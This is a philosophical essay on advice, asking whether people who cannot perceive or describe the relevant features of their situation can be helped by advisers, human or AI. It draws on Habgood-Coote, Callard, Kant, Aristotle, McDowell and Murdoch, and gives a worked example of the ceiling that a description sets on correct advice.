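# Advice for people who cannot describe their own circumstances, and the role of perception in practical advice

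## What advice is and what it needs from the person who asks

Advice is help with a decision that belongs to somebody else. The adviser may be a friend, a doctor, a lawyer, a newspaper columnist or, in recent years, a computer program. The person who receives the advice (the advisee) still has to decide and live with the result. Philosophers since Hobbes have asked how advice differs from an order and from a statement of fact. The adviser usually hasn't seen the situation and knows it only through what the advisee says. This raises the further questions of what the advisee must contribute before anyone can help, and what happens to people who cannot contribute it.

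In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) gives the example of Fred, who is thinking of leaving his hometown for some years. His partner intends to stay, and Fred does not know whether they should remain a couple. He takes the problem to his friend Alex, who asks about the relationship, ways of handling the distance and what the partner thinks of the move, but does not recommend anything.

Several steps lead from Fred's situation to what he finally does. He has to notice that there is something to decide, and he may not, since a person can drift towards a move for months while thinking only about jobs and rents. He has to describe the situation to Alex, and his description includes everything he tells her about his circumstances, his aims and the courses he thinks he could take. Somebody has to list the options, which are the actions open to Fred whether or not he has thought of them,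 such as separating, staying together or spending a trial year apart. Alex has to form a judgment, perhaps after asking clarifying questions to obtain facts missing from the description. Then Fred has to act on her answer, usually without her present.

In a real conversation the order is looser, because a good question can lead Fred to notice something he had overlooked. But early mistakes still affect the later steps. If Fred never mentions that his partner is caring for a sick parent, Alex can reason flawlessly and still address the wrong problem.

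*Mistakes We Make* (2002), a dissertation on moral perception, divides moral judgment into recognition, deliberation and decision. A person judging alone goes through all three. When someone asks for advice, two people share these stages, so the person asking has to describe to the adviser what they have recognised.

Noticing draws on practical perception, the ability to pick out the features of a particular situation that bear on what to do. People differ in this ability, and Lawrence Blum's *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) ranks the difference between those who see the moral features of their situations and those who miss them among the most important moral differences. It also warns that skill at deliberation may be useless without such perception. Practical wisdom, the usual translation of Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the broader, settled ability to judge well what to do in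 particular cases. *How to Guide with Words* (Kim 2025), a doctoral thesis on moral advice, appeals to practical wisdom because obligations, rights, consequences and personal commitments often conflict, and no one theory can always be relied on to settle the matter. Practical perception is at most a part of practical wisdom, since someone could notice a great deal and still choose badly.

### What counts as advice

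Thompson and Couper-Kuhlen (2023), in *Advice*, an encyclopedia entry for researchers who study conversation, report a commonly accepted view that to give advice is to advocate a future action for the recipient to carry out. This definition covers "Take up running" but not Alex's questions or much of what people find in advice columns. Habgood-Coote cites a study by Miriam Locher, who sorted the advice in 280 online columns by grammatical form. She found that 31 per cent of the advice consisted of imperatives inviting some future action, 52 per cent of declarative statements, and 9 per cent of questions inviting the reader to reflect.

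Some of those statements will have been implicit recommendations, but a statement can also leave the advisee to work out what to do. In another of Habgood-Coote's examples, Ruth tells Mark that there are frogs on the cycle path. If Mark does not know that the species is endangered, or does not realise that he might run one over, he may never conclude that he should take another route.

*A theory of advice* (Sneddon 2023) gives a more exact definition, on which one person advises another to do something if and only if she communicates about doing it in a way that intentionally presents it as "worth reasoning to". The adviser offers the action as a conclusion that the advisee would do well to reach by thinking, whereas a commander simply wants it done. The definition also covers beliefs, so one can advise a person to believe in evolution.

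Giving advice in this sense takes very little knowledge. A fool can present a foolish action as worth reasoning to. Even an action that the advisee cannot perform may qualify, although Sneddon allows that impossibility makes the advice worse when the adviser means it to be followed. Giving good advice takes more knowledge, and Sneddon gives three standards for quality: rational agency in general, the topic of the advice, and the advisee's particular situation. Suppose Alex had told Fred to wait six months before deciding anything. The advice might be coherent and agree with everything known about couples who live apart, but it would still be bad if Fred had to answer a job offer by Friday. Alex can bring logic and general knowledge to any conversation, but needs Fred to mention the deadline.

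Some advice requires many more facts of this sort than other advice does. Sneddon gives the example of a tip about grip for somebody trying tennis for the first time, which can be very good advice even if the beginner never plays again. He uses the example to argue against the view that good advice is advice the advisee would endorse over the life that follows. It also shows that an adviser sometimes needs to know very little about the advisee's life.

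Orders differ from advice in where their reasons come from. When a parent tells a teenager to be home by 10:30, the order itself gives the teenager a reason to be home by then, at least if the household has a curfew. If the same parent says not to drink more than two beers, and the house has no rule about drinking, the teenager may fairly ask what would be so bad about a third. According to Habgood-Coote, advice depends on reasons that existed before it was given. An adviser's standing therefore cannot make up for getting those reasons wrong.

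Philosophers disagree about an adviser's main intention. Joseph Raz thought it was to convey information, either about right and wrong or about plain facts. Eric Wiland holds that an adviser must intend to direct the advisee towards an action. Kim agrees with Wiland in classing advice with commands and requests, but distinguishes it from them as a "hearer-first directive", an attempt to guide someone's deliberation for that person's own sake. She also counts as advice some looser remarks that Wiland would exclude, such as "if I were you I would, but do what you want". On any of these views, the adviser has to know which facts matter to this advisee in order to report them or use them to guide the advisee.

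Marina Sbisà, whose rules for advice Kim revises, makes that requirement explicit. She requires an adviser to have authority in the field and competence about "the relevant features of the situation", especially those that bear on the advisee's goals. Kim replaces authority and competence with knowledge and experience, which allows for advice between friends. For Kim, someone who lacks these still gives advice, but the act is defective and misfires.

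Moral advice requires more than this. Advice on how to lie effectively may serve the advisee's goal very well, but in Kim's account a moral adviser would reject the lie whatever the goal. Such an adviser needs facts that are irrelevant to the advisee's own aims, such as who will be hurt, and the advisee may have had no reason to mention them.

### Deferring to an adviser and thinking with one

Habgood-Coote argues that most theories of advising assume what he calls the deference model, in which an ignorant advisee seeks out a wise adviser to defer to her judgment. The model suits a patient who asks a surgeon whether to have an operation. It requires a lot of the adviser, who has to know what this person should do in this situation, but seems to require little of the advisee beyond picking somebody trustworthy.

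That last impression is misleading whenever the adviser is not on the spot. The surgeon can examine the patient and look at a scan, but Alex cannot examine Fred's relationship. Even an advisee who has no idea what to do must know enough about what is going on to report it, and the model leaves this knowledge out. The argument from description, which holds that advice can be no better than the advisee's description allows, relies on this gap.

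Habgood-Coote himself proposes that advising is a way of thinking together. He takes the idea from Allan Gibbard, who holds that to ask for advice is to ask someone to join in your thinking about what to do. Adviser and advisee treat the advisee's problem as if they shared it. They are pretending, in the sense that the problem, the reasons bearing on it and the responsibility for settling it all remain the advisee's. Hannah is advising Tariq when she draws up a marathon plan for him, but once she starts phoning at dawn to get him out of bed, she is helping to carry out the project, and he may tell her to stop.

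On this view, an adviser can know less than the advisee and still be useful. Alex does not need to be an expert on relationships, but she works from Fred's beliefs and preferences, at least at first, so she has to find out what they are.

Habgood-Coote distinguishes four kinds of people who need advice. Someone too far out of his depth to deliberate responsibly needs a bare recommendation from an adviser he can trust. Someone who lacks facts needs to be told them. A person who has the facts and the skill but faces a high-stakes decision needs someone to think it through with, and so does a novice who wants to learn to decide better. Questions without recommendations suit the last two because they leave the decision to them and give them practice in making it.

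The list has no obvious place for a person who has lived through all the relevant facts but does not see which of them are relevant. He does not lack information in the ordinary sense. He may not feel out of his depth either, because he has missed the feature that makes his problem hard. Habgood-Coote allows that the four types are ideal cases that may not cover every possibility, and that real advisees often combine them. But this fifth type is especially difficult to advise, because he cannot tell an adviser which kind of help to give.

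### Callard's case against advice

In *Against Advice*, a column for the magazine *The Point*, the philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that advice, in one common sense of the word, can work at all. She distinguishes it from instructions and coaching. Instructions tell a person how to reach a goal that serves some further goal, such as getting to the library or putting toner in a printer, and a stranger can give them. Coaching changes what a person values or how well they value it, and it takes time because the coach and the learner have to build up a history. A philosophy teacher is one example, and Callard sees her therapist as a coach of sorts. Advice, in her sense, tries to get the results of coaching by the methods of instruction.

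Callard gives the example of an interviewer who asked the novelist Margaret Atwood for tips for new writers. Atwood recommended writing every day, though she had admitted in the same interview that she does not do so herself. Callard blames the request, because help in becoming a writer depends on where the particular beginner stands, her characteristic weaknesses, and which nudges she could use. "Only someone who knows her knows this", Callard writes.

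The economist Robin Hanson challenged Callard on the distinction in *Advice*, a recorded conversation from Minds Almost Meeting. He pointed out that buying shoes is a concrete goal, but nobody can recommend shoes to a stranger without knowing something about the stranger's feet. Callard accepted the point and refined her view. A shoe expert online can ask about size and past trouble, then name a pair. This is still instruction because the expert needs only information about the customer, whereas coaching also requires a relationship with her.

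The shoe case goes smoothly because the expert already knows which facts matter, and the customer can report them without understanding why the expert asks. An adviser who could draw up a similar list of relevant facts for Fred would need much less from him. It is far from clear whether such a list exists for decisions about partners, careers or wrongs done to friends.

Hanson's broader objection was that Callard had treated a difference of degree as a difference in kind. Advice gets harder as the goal gets vaguer and as the adviser knows less about the person, so the adviser should become more cautious. He cited the lecture he gives to new economics graduate students about common ways of failing. When Callard asked whether he would bet that it helps, he offered at least four to one that students who heard it would do somewhat better than students who had not, but conceded that detecting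 the difference would take a large sample. Nobody has run the comparison. One reason he expects such a small effect is that students may not recognise when they are in the situations he warned them about, even if the warnings are sound.

Callard's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because her definitions count much of what most people call advice as instruction. When Hanson recalled a colleague's warning that straying too far from standard economics would endanger his tenure, Callard classed it, with some hesitation, as instruction. Her argument applies to help with vague and personal ends from somebody who barely knows the person, and it is persuasive in those cases.

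### Stern's reply

Stern (2024) argues in *The Story of Advice* that the guidance Atwood's admirers wanted is possible but has become rare. He draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who thought that people were losing the ability to pass on experience. A traditional story, such as the parable of the Prodigal Son, leaves its events unexplained, so listeners can apply it to their own lives, whereas news comes already explained and soon loses its value. On this view, Atwood could have helped strangers by recounting her career thoughtfully and letting them work out what it suggested about their own.

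Callard partly concedes this. For almost thirty years she has remembered an image from Atwood's novel *Cat's Eye*, of a girl who peels the skin from the soles of her feet, and it has helped her understand herself. Atwood knew nothing about her, so Callard had to work out entirely for herself how the image applied to her life.

For Benjamin, counsel is a proposal about how an unfinished story might go on, so whoever seeks it must first "be able to tell the story". Callard expects the adviser to know the person, but Stern's remedy shifts much of that burden to the advisee, who must be able to give a connected account of their life and then recognise what in somebody else's story applies to it. Stern offers no example of a story helping a listener who could not do this.

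An adviser can sometimes help people describe their circumstances. In a talk handout, Sliwa (2019) describes what she calls hermeneutical advice, in which the adviser listens to the advisee's recollection of events and then frames it. Being told that one has a crush, or is the victim of intellectual theft, gives the advisee a way to organise what has happened. Sliwa is tempted to describe the ignorance that such advice relieves as an inability to tell a coherent story about one's situation. This is very nearly a failure to meet Benjamin's condition, but one that an adviser might remedy, provided the advisee can recall some of what happened.

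Hanson had opened his conversation with Callard by reading out ChatGPT's answers about who gives advice and who asks for it, and he treated them as the conventional view from which to start. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Someone who brings Fred's problem to such a system is in much the same position as the online shoe expert's customer. The adviser has wide general knowledge, but its information about the case comes mainly from what the person types, including answers to any follow-up questions.

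## The argument that advice depends on the advisee's description

An adviser who depends on what the advisee says seems least useful to people who do not know what to say. The argument from description is a statement of this worry in four premises and a conclusion.

1. An adviser who is not present knows the case only through the advisee's description.
2. A good description selects, from everything the advisee could mention, the facts and options that bear on the decision.
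3. Selecting them takes practical perception.
4. The people who most need advice lack practical perception.
5. Therefore advice helps least the people who need it most.

For example, a worker writes to an adviser to ask whether she should report a colleague who keeps making mistakes. She should report him if he is careless, but talk to him first if he is ill. She has seen him leave early for appointments and hold on to the desk when he stands up, but she leaves this out because it has not occurred to her that it is connected to his mistakes. The adviser tells her to report him, which would be sensible advice if he were careless.

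### Where the premises come from

Several writers have stated parts of this argument, mostly while discussing something else, but none of them draws its conclusion.

An advice newsletter from Chaco Canyon explains most plainly how an adviser depends on the advisee's description. In its example, Sam asks Amy for advice. Sam's account may be abbreviated, slanted or badly distorted, Amy may misunderstand it, and Sam may then misunderstand her answer. According to the newsletter, the process has a good chance of working if both are honest and open and put in the time, but most people don't do this. Under the argument from description, even these may not be enough, because the worker could be entirely honest, spend a whole evening on her message and still not mention the appointments.

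*Living a Christian Life*, a Catholic guide to moral questions, makes the narrower claim that some choices depend in the end on a person's awareness of their own emotions, which nobody else has access to. In such cases, the guide says advisers must not advocate one alternative over another, but should ask questions and help the person examine their emotions. It therefore treats poor self-awareness as something an adviser can help with.

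The clearest support for the premises about selection comes from work on testing AI systems. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests of moral reasoning present a short case whose morally relevant features are already picked out. Whoever prepared the case has then done the hardest part of the reasoning for the system. Outside a test, a moral adviser must first work out which features matter, an ability Kilov and colleagues call moral sensitivity. For example, someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to attend to the injury and ignore the day of the week, the light and the person's clothes.

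The philosopher Seth Lazar comes closest to making the whole argument in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). He writes that anyone who has reduced a real choice to fewer than 500 words has already done "almost all the work of moral sensitivity". Lazar was explaining why written cases are a limited test of machines, but an advisee who types out a problem for an adviser has to do the same work without a philosopher's training.

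Lazar's remark is an estimate, and it covers only one part of moral reasoning. On his account, a competent reasoner must also connect the relevant features with reasons and combine those reasons into a cogent argument for a sensible conclusion. An adviser who receives a good 500-word description can therefore still contribute a lot. But the worker's message about her colleague may also be 500 words long, and the adviser could not tell from its length or fluency that it describes the situation badly.

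None of these writers holds that the people who most need advice lack practical perception. Blum thinks that people differ greatly in moral perception, but those who perceive least may not be those who most need advice. Kilov and colleagues even say that humans do this filtering effortlessly, which is plausible for an injured stranger in the street but much less so for a colleague whose illness looks like carelessness. The premise is false as a claim about everyone who needs advice. Habgood-Coote's advisee, who has the facts and the skill but faces a high-stakes decision, needs advice and can describe the problem well. The argument can therefore apply only to some of the people who need advice, and its importance depends on how many of them there are.

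### How strong the conclusion is

"Advice helps least" can mean that advice cannot help these people at all, that it can help them only up to a limit, or that helping them takes more effort.

Some advice, such as general warnings and routine precautions, can still help people who cannot describe their circumstances, because it does not depend on what they have left out. Sneddon's tip about how to grip a tennis racket is useful to a beginner who can say nothing informative about their own game. An adviser can also safely tell the worker to write down what she saw and when, since she would do well to keep a record whether her colleague is careless or ill.

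The claim about a ceiling is more limited and much harder to reject. Any given description limits how often advice based on it can be right, however clever the adviser. A better description would raise that ceiling. By asking enough questions, talking at length or visiting the workplace, an adviser might learn what a perceptive advisee would have said at the start. The unperceptive advisee may then get equally good advice, but somebody has to spend the extra time. A friend with a free evening may not mind, but a lawyer who bills by the hour will charge more.

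### People who never ask, and advice that still has to be applied

The argument begins when the advisee describes a problem, but people can fail earlier, by not noticing the problem. Suppose the worker thinks her colleague's mistakes are normal for a busy month. She sees nothing to decide, so she doesn't ask anybody for advice. A better adviser would not help her, because somebody else would have to raise the matter first.

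People who ask for advice have at least noticed that they have a problem. Someone who studied only letters to advice columns, or only conversations with chatbots, would therefore miss the people with the least practical perception, and might conclude that advisees describe their problems rather well. Even if that is true of people who ask, it may not be true of everyone who would have benefited from advice.

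The advisee then has the further difficulty of applying the answer. Immanuel Kant gave the classic explanation of why this takes judgement. *Theory and practice* (2001) recounts that a man named Garve had criticised Kant's ethical theory as fine in theory but unworkable in practice. Kant answered him in 1793 and conceded that there is always a gap between theory and practice.

A rule is general, so somebody has to decide whether a particular case falls under it. A second rule for when to apply the first would also be general, so somebody would have to decide whether that one applies. As Kant argues in *On the Common Saying* (1793), this "would go on to infinity", so at some point a person must judge that a case falls under a rule without using a further rule to decide.

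Suppose an adviser tells the worker to report any colleague whose mistakes put others in danger. Her colleague has been sending orders to the wrong addresses, and she wonders whether that counts. The adviser explains that a mistake puts others in danger if it could lead to an injury. One of the lost parcels contained spare parts for a hospital, so now she has to judge whether delaying them could lead to an injury. Each explanation narrows the question, but she still has to judge for herself whether it applies to her case.

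Kant's examples are mostly about advisers. He mentions physicians and jurists who did well in their studies but, in the translation that *Theory and practice* quotes, do not know what to do "when asked to give advice". Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, develops the physician example by describing a doctor who has the concept of typhoid but cannot recognise a patient who has it. The adviser needs judgement to apply general knowledge to the advisee's description, and the advisee also needs judgement to apply the advice to the situation.

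The regress shows that applying advice always takes some judgement, but not how much. "Ring the manager on this number before five" takes hardly any. An adviser can therefore leave little to the advisee's judgement by being specific, but this requires detailed knowledge of the case. Someone who describes their case badly will tend to get vague advice, which leaves more to their own judgement.

In a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant calls a lack of judgement stupidity and says there is no remedy for it. But in the same work he calls examples the "go-cart" of judgement, a frame for somebody learning to walk, and says that people who naturally lack judgement cannot do without them. According to Dunn, Kant also thought that people sharpen their judgement through practice and experience, although nobody can teach it to them. An adviser might therefore do better to tell the worker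 about a similar case than to give her a more elaborate rule. She would still have to notice the similarity, but that may be easier when she has a particular person to compare her colleague with.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose reading of Kant Dunn discusses, gives a reason to doubt that people who describe situations badly will also apply advice badly. She argues that practical judgement concerns an act that nobody has performed yet, so there is no particular act to describe, and practical judgement cannot consist in finding the salient description of something. She considers judging an existing situation a theoretical task. Dunn disagrees with her reading of Kant, because Kant writes of bringing a possible action under a law and so seems to treat an action as a particular case even before anyone performs it.

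Whichever of them is right about Kant, describing a situation and applying advice to it seem to be different tasks. "Talk to him first" names a type of action, and the worker still has to find the right moment, place and words. Someone who failed to see that her colleague was ill might be very tactful once she knew, while someone who saw it at once might raise it in front of the whole office. Poor description and poor application are both obstacles to good advice, but a person can have one problem without the other.

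### The ceiling on right answers

The claim about the ceiling rests on a short proof. Suppose that two situations lead to the same description but call for different acts. An adviser who has only the description cannot tell the situations apart, so she must give both advisees the same answer, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because raising the chance of being right in one situation lowers it equally in the other.

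Suppose that 100 workers ask, in the same words, whether to report a colleague's mistakes. Seventy should report the colleague because he is careless, and the other 30 should talk to him first because he is ill. The best single answer is to report the colleague, which is right for 70 of the workers. Even an adviser who knew everything about ethics, employment and medicine could not do better from those words alone.

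If 15 of the 30 workers with an ill colleague mention some sign of illness, and none of the other 70 workers does, the adviser can tell those 15 to talk first and the remaining 85 to report. This advice is right for the 15 and for the 70 whose colleagues are careless, so the adviser can now give at most 85 right answers out of 100.

The same method works for any set of descriptions. For each description, one sorts the people who would send it according to which act is right for them, and counts the largest group. The ceiling is the sum of these counts, Σ_m max_a N(m, a), where N(m, a) is the number of people who send description m and for whom act a is right.

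A detail raises the ceiling only if it distinguishes between people who should do different things. Some careless colleagues also look tired or leave early, and workers may mention this. The table shows what happens as more workers mention it.

| Workers who mention a sign of illness | Best answer to those who mention it | Best answer to the rest | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None needed | Report | 70 |
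| 15 of the 30, none of the 70 | Talk first (right for 15 of 15) | Report (right for 70 of 85) | 85 |
| 15 of the 30, 10 of the 70 | Talk first (right for 15 of 25) | Report (right for 60 of 75) | 75 |
| 15 of the 30, 20 of the 70 | Report (right for 20 of 35) | Report (right for 50 of 65) | 70 |

In the last row, the adviser can still learn something from the sign, since half of the workers with an ill colleague mention it and fewer than a third of the others do. But the best answer is now the same whether or not a worker mentions it, so using the sign does not increase the number of right answers.

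The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general theorem about such comparisons in 1951 and extended it in 1953. Under this theorem, one source of information about an uncertain situation is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when one could produce the second by garbling the first, which means discarding parts of it or adding noise without looking at the situation again. A message that leaves out the signs of illness is a garbled version of one that includes them. The fuller message is therefore never worse for an adviser who makes the best use of it, although an ordinary adviser may find the extra detail distracting.

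Blackwell's theorem concerns every possible decision, and a detail that is useless for one may matter for another. Suppose that reporting an ill colleague does three units of harm, and that delaying over a careless one does only one. If no worker mentions a sign, telling all 100 to report would do 90 units of harm and telling them all to talk first would do 70. The adviser should now tell them to talk first, even though this is right for only 30 of them. With the signs in the table's last row, she can instead tell the 35 who mention a sign to talk first, which does 20 units of harm, and the other 65 to report, which does 45. The total falls from 70 units to 65, so the signs reduce harm even though they added no right answers.

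Many pairs of descriptions have no general ranking. One worker might write that a colleague looks unwell, and another might write that the same colleague's mistakes could injure a customer. Neither message is a garbled version of the other, so which is more useful depends on the decision. It is therefore hard to call people good or bad describers in general, since a worker who overlooks illness may be very alert to danger.

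### Ways round the ceiling

The advisee need not understand the significance of what she has written. If the worker mentions in passing that she has to cover for her colleague on Tuesday afternoons because of his appointments, the adviser can make the connection she missed. A philosopher who answers questions from the public on the website AskPhilosophers observes that people's accounts of their moral worries often contain an unnoticed presupposition, and that philosophers are good at spotting these. Such cases weaken the inference from poor perception to poor advice. The message must contain the relevant facts, but the advisee need not have included them because she saw that they were relevant. A long, rambling message may serve an unperceptive advisee better than a short, tidy one, since she is likely to cut facts the adviser needs.

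The ceiling also holds only if no single act would be appropriate in both situations. If asking the colleague how he has been lately were a reasonable first step whether he is careless or ill, the adviser could recommend it to all 100 workers and be right every time. There is no such act in the example, by stipulation, but there often is in real cases.

An adviser can also ask a clarifying question, which gives her a different description with its own limit on how good her advice can be. Or she can give conditional advice, telling every worker to talk to the colleague first if he may be ill and to report him otherwise. This advice is correct for all 100 workers, but each has to judge whether her colleague may be ill. It will help those who noticed signs of illness but left them out because they seemed irrelevant to the question. A worker who has seen the appointments and thinks nothing of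 them may read the same advice, decide that her colleague is healthy, and report him.

### Whether the people who need advice most gain least from it

An advisee can gain a lot from advice even when the ceiling is low, because the gain also depends on how she would have done alone. Suppose the 100 workers would each have tossed a coin between reporting and talking first. They would have been right 50 times on average, so an adviser who is right 70 times gives them 20 more right choices. If they all disliked reporting people and would always have talked first, they would have been right only 30 times, and the gain would be 40.

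In a group of 100 perceptive workers facing the same mixture of situations, 90 would choose rightly on their own. Their excellent descriptions would allow an adviser to be right in 95 cases. They receive better advice than the first group and end up with better choices, but the advice adds only five right choices. In this example, advice helps the unperceptive workers more, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion. The premises support the claim that unperceptive people get worse advice than others. Showing that they also benefit less requires a further assumption about how they would manage alone.

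The calculation depends on the adviser knowing that about 70 in 100 of these colleagues are careless. She could learn this only from other cases, and she may have it wrong. If she believes that most such colleagues are ill, she will tell everyone to talk first and be right about 30 times in 100. The ceiling is the most a perfect adviser could achieve, and a real one may fall well short of it.

Advice can also do harm when advisees perceive more than they can describe. Suppose some workers would choose correctly 80 times out of 100 because they sense that something is wrong with a colleague, but they cannot put this into words, so they send an adviser the same message as everyone else. If they follow her advice and she is right 70 times out of 100, they make ten fewer correct choices than they would have made by ignoring her, and they have no obvious way of knowing this.

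People want more from advice than right answers. Benziman (2019), in *The Ethics of Advice*, argues that someone who seeks advice need not believe that the adviser is better placed to know what they ought to do. They may get what they want even from an adviser who is right no more often than they are. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), raise a related worry about tests of AI systems as moral advisers, which mostly check whether the systems match human judgements. But someone who asks whether to report a colleague usually also wants to do the right thing, so any limit that their description puts on the adviser's accuracy still matters.

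### Which premises need evidence

The ceiling and Kant's regress don't need experimental support, but most of the premises do. The premise that a good description includes the facts and options bearing on the decision is close to a definition. The premise that an absent adviser has only the description to go on is true by stipulation in the example, but how often it holds in life is an empirical question. A friend may already know the colleague, and a lawyer can ask to see the emails.

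Selecting the facts probably takes practical perception in some subjects but not in others. The online shoe expert's customer doesn't need it because the expert already knows what to ask, and the argument fails for any other decision where the adviser knows this.

The premise that the people who most need advice lack practical perception requires the most evidence, and its meaning is unclear. If "need" means how much someone would gain from an ideal adviser who could see everything, people with poor perception will tend to need advice more, because they make more mistakes that such an adviser could correct. There will still be exceptions, such as a perceptive person who lacks medical knowledge. If "need" means how much is at stake, poor perception does not imply greater need, and only observation could show whether people who face the gravest choices see them less clearly than others do.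 A researcher would have to show people a situation, on film or in person, and compare what they reported with what mattered in it. A written case would not be a fair test, because its author would already have selected which details to report.

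## Seeing what matters in a situation

The worker had watched her colleague leave for his appointments without seeing that the appointments mattered. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition treat seeing what matters as a kind of perception, and hold that good practical judgement depends on it. They disagree about how people acquire this ability and how much of it one person can pass on to another in words.

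### Aristotle on particulars

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes moral virtue as a mean between two faults. He says that anybody can get angry, but that it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. He adds that it is also hard to work out by reasoning how far someone may stray from the mean before deserving blame. That depends on the particulars of the case, and "the decision rests with perception".

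In Book 6 Aristotle compares this kind of perception to seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle, and distinguishes it from seeing a colour or hearing a sound. Someone could presumably see all three lines and miss the triangle, much as the worker saw the early departures and missed the illness. Aristotle also observes that someone deliberating about water can go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad or by not knowing that this water is heavy. An adviser can explain in a letter that heavy water is bad, but someone who has the water must find out whether it is heavy.

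Aristotle thinks young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because familiarity with particulars takes years of experience. He therefore recommends listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say, since "experience has given them an eye". This is a good reason to take experienced people's advice even when they cannot explain it.

Aristotle discusses advice more directly in Book 3, where he says that we call in others to help us deliberate about important questions when we distrust our own ability to decide. In the same chapter he says that nobody deliberates about particular facts, such as whether this is bread or whether it is properly baked, because we settle them by perception. If we deliberated about everything, we would never stop, a problem similar to the regress that Kant later found in applying rules. The help Aristotle describes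 therefore starts from particulars that somebody has already perceived, and he doesn't discuss what happens when the person asking has perceived them badly.

An adviser needs what Aristotle calls *sunesis*, usually translated as "understanding", which is the ability to judge soundly what somebody else says about practical matters. Russell (2009), in *Practical Intelligence*, calls it comprehension and describes it as an ability to "read" a situation, which includes recognising what is salient and assessing how far to trust one's information. An adviser with this ability might notice that the worker has not mentioned when her colleague's mistakes began.

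Scholars still discuss how much Aristotle meant by perception. Conderana Cerrillo, in *Ethical perception*, argues that Book 6 contains a doctrine of ethical perception as well as one of ethically relevant perception. The difference matters for the worker, who perceived an ethically relevant fact when she saw her colleague hold on to the desk but did not perceive it as a reason to ask how he was.

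Aristotle also gives advice to people who cannot reliably find the mean. They should keep away from whichever extreme is worse, learn from their own pleasures and pains which way they tend to err, and then lean the other way, as people do to straighten a bent stick. He adds that they should be most suspicious of pleasure, because nobody judges it impartially. He considers this approach second best, but readers can use it without an adviser who knows their case if they know roughly what tempts them.

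### A sensitivity that no set of rules captures

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) develops these remarks into a theory of virtue. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". The kind person need not have the concept of kindness and may think of a kind act only as the thing to do. On this account, somebody could have excellent practical perception and still give an adviser a poor description of their situation.

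Kindness also takes more than sensitivity to feelings. Sometimes a plan will upset one person, but the important fact is that another person has a right to it. A kind person must be able to recognize such cases, and that ability is part of fairness. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity, and that we use the names of particular virtues to sort the ways it shows itself.

McDowell argues that no set of written rules could capture what this sensitivity detects. However subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike their own author as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. An opponent might reply that she must be following a more complicated rule she has not yet been able to state, since otherwise her judgements would not be consistent. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes the correct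 series up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced he is going on in the same way. Nothing he did earlier ruled this out. So even in arithmetic, going on correctly depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and a moral judgement is no less rational for depending on one too.

The example is a good reply to the claim that consistency requires a statable rule, but it does not show that every attempt to write rules will fail. McDowell's main reason for thinking they all will is that the alternative looks implausible for any adult moral outlook. Rules for a narrow field may do quite well. The worker's employer could write a sensible page on when to report a mistake, and it would cover most cases.

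If rules do not settle what to do, something else must explain why a good person acts on one concern rather than another. McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. If she had also promised the host to come, both the promise and her friend's trouble could move her, and no ranking of friendship and promises made in advance would fit every case. McDowell explains her choice by saying that she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact, a use of "salient" that he takes from the philosopher David Wiggins.

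Perception also affects how people understand their aims. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes a means that brings about an end, such as a drug that relieves pain, from something that is itself part of the end. Comforting the friend is plausibly part of being a good friend, and only loosely a means to it. As Wiggins reads Aristotle, working out what the end consists of is partly an intellectual problem and belongs to practical wisdom.

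McDowell goes further and says that the salient fact silences other considerations. When a brave person sees that she must face a danger, she does not see the risk in that situation as a reason to run away, even an outweighed one. *Virtuous Construal in Defense of Silencing* reports that the rival view, on which stronger reasons override weaker ones, appears to dominate the literature. The paper defends McDowell, arguing that silencing does not require virtuous people to be unfeeling and may also happen to people who are not virtuous.

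The dispute affects what an adviser can infer when an advisee leaves something out. If reasons only outweigh one another, a careful advisee can list them all and say roughly how much each matters to her. But if some reasons are silenced, meaning they don't count at all in the situation, even a perceptive advisee may not mention them. Someone infatuated with a new partner may also leave out a friend's warning because it no longer seems to count, and the adviser cannot tell this omission from the perceptive advisee's. The adviser may need to ask about a danger even when a brave advisee is right to disregard it, because McDowell allows that the size of the risk affects whether courage requires facing it.

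McDowell thinks that people can teach this sensitivity, but not with a formula. A teacher shows the pupil what to do in a few cases and says something about why, and the pupil somehow becomes able to handle new ones. The examples imply an "and so on" that the pupil can follow only after catching on. When somebody fails to see what matters in a case, a skilful description of it may change their mind, and so may a reminder of the point of a concept. A colleague in the same room could help the worker this way by describing what they had both watched.

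### Two ways of seeing the same person

Iris Murdoch's best-known example is about changing one's own perception. In *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), a woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, but always treats her well. In time she suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and makes herself look again. She comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch lets us imagine that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so that the change in the woman's view cannot be due to a change in the daughter-in-law's behaviour.

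If the mother-in-law had written to an adviser before and after this change, both letters would have been sincere and about the same conduct, but the adviser might have recommended keeping a distance after the first and a long visit after the second. The adviser could have asked what the daughter-in-law actually said and did, but the mother-in-law would still have chosen which incidents to report. The kinder letter would not necessarily be the more accurate one, since people also deceive themselves out of affection. Murdoch asks us to suppose that the second view is just in this case.

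The mother-in-law learns to see better without a teacher, by paying attention and being honest about her motives. Murdoch considers this hard moral work. An adviser could get her to begin by asking whether she might be jealous, but she would still have to do the work herself.

In *Moral perception and particularity*, which acknowledges Murdoch's influence, Blum complains that philosophers' heavy focus on rules and choices has hidden the importance of perception. In his subway case, John and Joan are sitting in a carriage with no free seats, and a woman in her thirties is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John sees her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable.

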